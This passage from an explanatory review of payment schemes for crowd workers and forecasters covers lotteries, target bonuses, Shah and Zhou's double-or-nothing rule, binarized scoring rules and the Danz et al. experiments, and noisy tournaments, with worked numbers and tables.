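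The experts had expected the opposite. People choosing between gambles often treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and about half the experts thought the 1% lottery would beat the certain cent. DellaVigna and Pope found four earlier experiments that compared lotteries with certain pay for completing surveys or tests. Certain pay did better by an average of 0.09 standard deviations in those experiments and by 0.20 in their own. When they weighted the earlier papers by citations, lotteries did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

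Ordinary risk aversion probably doesn't explain the lottery's poor result. With the risk aversion of 0.001 per dollar used in earlier examples, a 1% chance of $19 would be only about 2% less motivating than certain pay. A worker would need to be about 80 times as risk-averse to treat that 1% chance as 0.2%, and would then value a coin flip for $100 at less than $10. More plausibly, workers ignored such a small chance or doubted that a stranger would pay $19 for ten minutes of key presses. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

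### Bonuses for reaching a target

DellaVigna and Pope offered another group a flat 40 cents for scoring at least 2,000 points. This group averaged 2,136 points, almost the same as the workers paid 4 cents per 100 points. The flat payment cost at most 40 cents per worker, compared with about 84 cents for paying per 100 points.

A target bonus gives no reason to continue after reaching the target, and these workers slowed down in the last three minutes. The bonus still bought the same output for less than half the price, probably because the target was well placed, given that people paid 1 cent per 100 points averaged just over 2,000 points. A threshold that workers can reach only by luck motivates them much less, as discussed in the previous section. Doubling the bonus to 80 cents added 52 points, which could be due to chance.

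Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, found that higher pay on Mechanical Turk led people to do more work but not better work. People who received more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid. But paying by quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

Ho, Slivkins, Suri and Vaughan (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that bonuses for quality improved the work only on tasks where trying harder leads to better results. The bonus had to be large enough for workers to notice, but the exact standard they had to meet made little difference. Since a higher standard makes the bonus less certain, this suggests that moderate uncertainty does little harm.

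They also found that workers see even fixed pay as partly conditional, because employers on Mechanical Turk can reject poor work. Experiments that compare a bonus with fixed pay may therefore understate how much incentives matter.

### Double or nothing

Workers who receive a fixed amount for each right answer have a reason to guess when they don't know. Shah and Zhou (2016), in *Double or Nothing*, add an "I'm not sure" option and a bonus that makes it worth using. The employer hides a few check questions with known answers among the others. With three check questions and a maximum bonus of 80 cents, the rule is:

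- The bonus starts at 10 cents.
- Each right answer to a check question doubles it.
- Each "I'm not sure" leaves it unchanged.
- Any wrong answer to a check question reduces it to zero.

If a worker is right with probability p, answering multiplies their expected bonus by 2p, so answering is worthwhile only if p is above 50%. The employer can set a different threshold T by multiplying the bonus by 1/T for each right answer. With G check questions, the bonus then starts at Tᴳ times the maximum.

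Other rules also reward honest skipping. For example, the employer could pay 26.7 cents for each right answer to a check question and half as much for each skip. Shah and Zhou rule this out with their "no free lunch" condition, which says that workers who answer one or more check questions, all incorrectly, must receive the minimum payment. If the minimum is zero, double or nothing is the only rule that meets this condition and makes honest answering and skipping the best strategy.

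1. A worker whose confidence is exactly T must be indifferent between answering and skipping, whatever happens on the other questions. Therefore T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped.
2. If one answer is wrong and the worker skips the other check questions, the condition sets pay at zero. Now suppose the worker answers one of the skipped questions. By step 1, the weighted average of pay if right and pay if wrong is zero. Neither can be negative, so both are zero. Repeating this for the other questions shows that a single wrong answer always reduces pay to zero.
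3. If no answer is wrong, the equation becomes T × (pay if right) = pay if skipped. Each right answer therefore multiplies pay by 1/T, and the maximum bonus determines the starting amount.

A slightly stronger condition, that workers who skip everything also get nothing, is impossible to meet, because workers who are unsure of every answer would then lose nothing by guessing.

The table compares double or nothing with paying 26.7 cents per right answer. One worker answers all three yes-or-no check questions with 80% accuracy, and the other guesses. The last row shows how many tasks each worker must do before the first worker's expected lead in pay reaches two standard deviations.

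| | Double or nothing | Pay per right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average bonus at 80% accuracy | 41 cents | 64 cents |
| Standard deviation relative to that average | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Average bonus for guessing | 10 cents | 40 cents |
| Tasks needed to tell the two apart | 10 | 6 |

Under double or nothing, the more accurate worker gets the full 80 cents with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and otherwise gets nothing. On average, this worker earns about four times as much as the guesser, compared with 1.6 times under pay per right answer. Double or nothing therefore rewards accuracy more, but the resulting pay is a noisier measure of who is accurate.

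Under double or nothing, adding check questions makes this worker's pay noisier relative to its average, although more questions usually make pay steadier and Shah and Zhou say that they reduce its variance. With seven check questions, the chance of the full bonus falls to 21% and the standard deviation rises to 1.9 times average pay, compared with 0.19 times for pay per right answer.

Shah and Zhou assume that workers care only about average pay, because they do tens or hundreds of tasks a day and luck averages out. Over 100 tasks like the one above, the relative standard deviation falls below 10%. But if workers judge each task separately, risk aversion changes their answers. For example, a worker who values money in proportion to its square root will answer only when at least 71% confident, although the employer set the threshold at 50%. Shah and Zhou show how to correct for this if the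 employer knows the worker's attitude to risk. In this example, the bonus would start at 1.25 cents and have to quadruple with each right answer, so the correction makes pay vary even more.

Shah and Zhou tested the rule on nine tasks, including recognizing dog breeds and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers earned a fixed amount per right answer to the check questions and could not skip any. Another 35 could skip questions and were paid double or nothing, and 35 more had a version with several levels of confidence, for a total of 945 worker-task pairs. Workers under the new rules made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, usually for the same total cost or less. On the five multiple-choice tasks, they also combined several workers' answers by majority vote. Double or nothing with the skip option usually reduced errors there too, often by half or more.

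These results don't show that the payment rule caused the improvement, because only the workers paid by double or nothing could skip questions. Shah and Zhou's simulations suggest that skipping alone could explain it. The simulations included no payments, yet majority votes were more accurate when workers skipped questions on which their confidence was below 75% than when they answered everything. The largest possible bonus was also 25% to 100% larger under double or nothing, going by the amounts Shah and Zhou list. To isolate the effect of the rule, an experiment would need a group that can skip but receives steadier pay with the same maximum bonus.

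Shah and Zhou call their experiments preliminary and don't expect people to master a payment rule in a few short tasks. They argue that the rule's theoretical properties matter more in the long run, once workers have had time to look for ways to game it.

### Paying for honest forecasts by lottery

A lottery can also remove the effect of risk aversion. Under an ordinary proper scoring rule, a risk-averse forecaster may report a probability closer to 50% than they believe, because this makes their pay steadier. Hossain and Okui (2010), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, avoid this by paying a fixed prize if the forecast's error is smaller than a random number. If the error is squared and the random number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a more accurate forecast has a better chance of winning. Since there are only two possible payments, anyone who prefers the larger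 one should want the highest chance of getting it, however much they dislike risk.

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this rule in a laboratory with University of Pittsburgh students. A computer chose a red or a blue urn, and the students knew the probability of red. In each of ten rounds, their first task was to report that probability, for a chance to win $8. The table shows their chances of winning when the probability of red was 80%.

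| Report | Chance if red | Chance if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

All the students were told that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. Groups of about 60 received different amounts of further information. The next table covers rounds in which the true probability wasn't 50%. A report counts as false if it differed from the true probability.

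| Information about the payment | False reports | False reports towards 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| Description of the lottery, without numbers | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Description and the two chances for each report | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 39.8% | 16.9% |

Showing students the exact incentives therefore made them much less honest. Another group started without these details but saw their chances of winning after each round. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two, counting rounds with a true probability of 50%. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards 50%, but it reanalyses the same data, so it isn't independent evidence.

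Three possible causes are risk aversion, misunderstanding and low stakes. Risk aversion should not matter under this rule. Danz and colleagues measured the students' attitudes to risk separately and found that these attitudes did not predict their false reports.

Misunderstanding explains part of the result. Even students who didn't see the chances misreported 20.3% of the time, which is 38% of the rate among those who did. Danz and colleagues attribute this share to the task itself, including confusion about what to report. The calculator eliminated another 25%, which suggests that some students had trouble combining the two chances into one.

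The remaining 37% seems to come from the incentives themselves. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers a student's chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue, which may feel like a good hedge. A report of 50% gives a 75% chance whichever urn the computer chose, and several students said this was why they chose it. This split is approximate, because it assumes that each change in the information removed a single cause. But when Danz and colleagues ran a version with no forecasting, in which people chose between pairs of chances like those in the table, a large majority still didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning.

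Weak stakes can't be the only cause, because the stakes were the same for students who saw no details and mostly told the truth. But weak stakes did mean that hedging cost little. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. Students also couldn't have detected this loss from their winnings, which are so noisy that the difference would reach two standard deviations only after about 11,000 rounds with each report.

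The false reports can also change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which people estimate how they rank in a group of four. When participants saw no details of the incentives, men rated their chance of being first 15 percentage points higher than women with similar performance did. The gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant when participants saw the details.

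Evidence from online participants also casts doubt on complicated payment rules. Danz and colleagues tested the ordinary quadratic rule online and found that explaining its incentives raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2% when the true probability wasn't 50%. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compares the lottery rule and another theoretically correct method with simply asking people for their beliefs, and reports that the correct methods did not always produce better data.

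A designer may therefore get more honest forecasts by telling people that honesty pays and leaving out the numbers. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this because incentives are meant to influence people who know about them. The approach is also unlikely to keep working with regular online workers, who can learn from experience as the students in the feedback group did.

### Tournaments for crowd workers

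Another way to pay workers is to rank them and give prizes to the best. When DellaVigna and Pope rewarded their experts for accurate forecasts, they decided against paying the top five because this could have encouraged risky forecasts. Instead, they picked five experts at random and paid each $1,000 minus an amount proportional to their mean squared error.

In *High-Effort Crowds*, Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023) recommend tournaments because tournaments can motivate effort cheaply when pay can't be negative. Suppose a job has ten yes-or-no check questions. A careful worker gets 80% right, a careless one gets 50%, and workers need an extra 10 cents to make care worth the effort. Care adds three right answers on average, so a piece rate must be at least 3.3 cents per right answer to motivate care. A careful worker then earns about 27 cents on average, much of it for answers that a guesser would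 also get right.

Now suppose two workers compete for one prize. If both are careful, each wins half the time. A worker who stops being careful wins only about 8% of the time, so a prize of 24 cents is enough to make being careful worthwhile. This costs the employer 12 cents per worker, less than half as much as the piece rate.

But the workers' pay is noisier. Each careful worker receives either 24 cents or nothing, and the standard deviation of this pay equals its average. This is as noisy as the 50% bonus in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, which motivated people almost as well as certain pay. A single prize for 100 workers would be more like their 1% lottery, which motivated people much less.

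As in the forecasting contests discussed earlier, a prize for coming first can undermine honesty, even if honest answers earn the highest average score. This is a risk when the employer has no answer key and scores workers against their peers.

Zhang and Schoenebeck show that adding noise to the scores can preserve honesty, much as a lottery for points does in those contests. In the example with ten questions, the difference between two workers' scores is always between −10 and 10. Suppose the employer adds a random number to this difference, drawn uniformly from the same range. A worker's chance of winning is then

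(10 + own score − rival's score) / 20.

Each extra point now raises the chance of winning by exactly 5 percentage points, whatever the scores, so only the average score matters.

The added noise also weakens the reward for effort. Being careful now raises the chance of winning by only 15 percentage points instead of 42, so the prize has to rise from 24 cents to 67. The tournament then costs 33 cents per worker, which is more than the piece rate. Adding less noise would preserve some of the savings, but honesty would then be only approximately the best strategy. Zhang and Schoenebeck's simulations, based on real data, suggest that a compromise can work, since their tournaments greatly reduced the cost of motivating effort while keeping honest reporting worthwhile.
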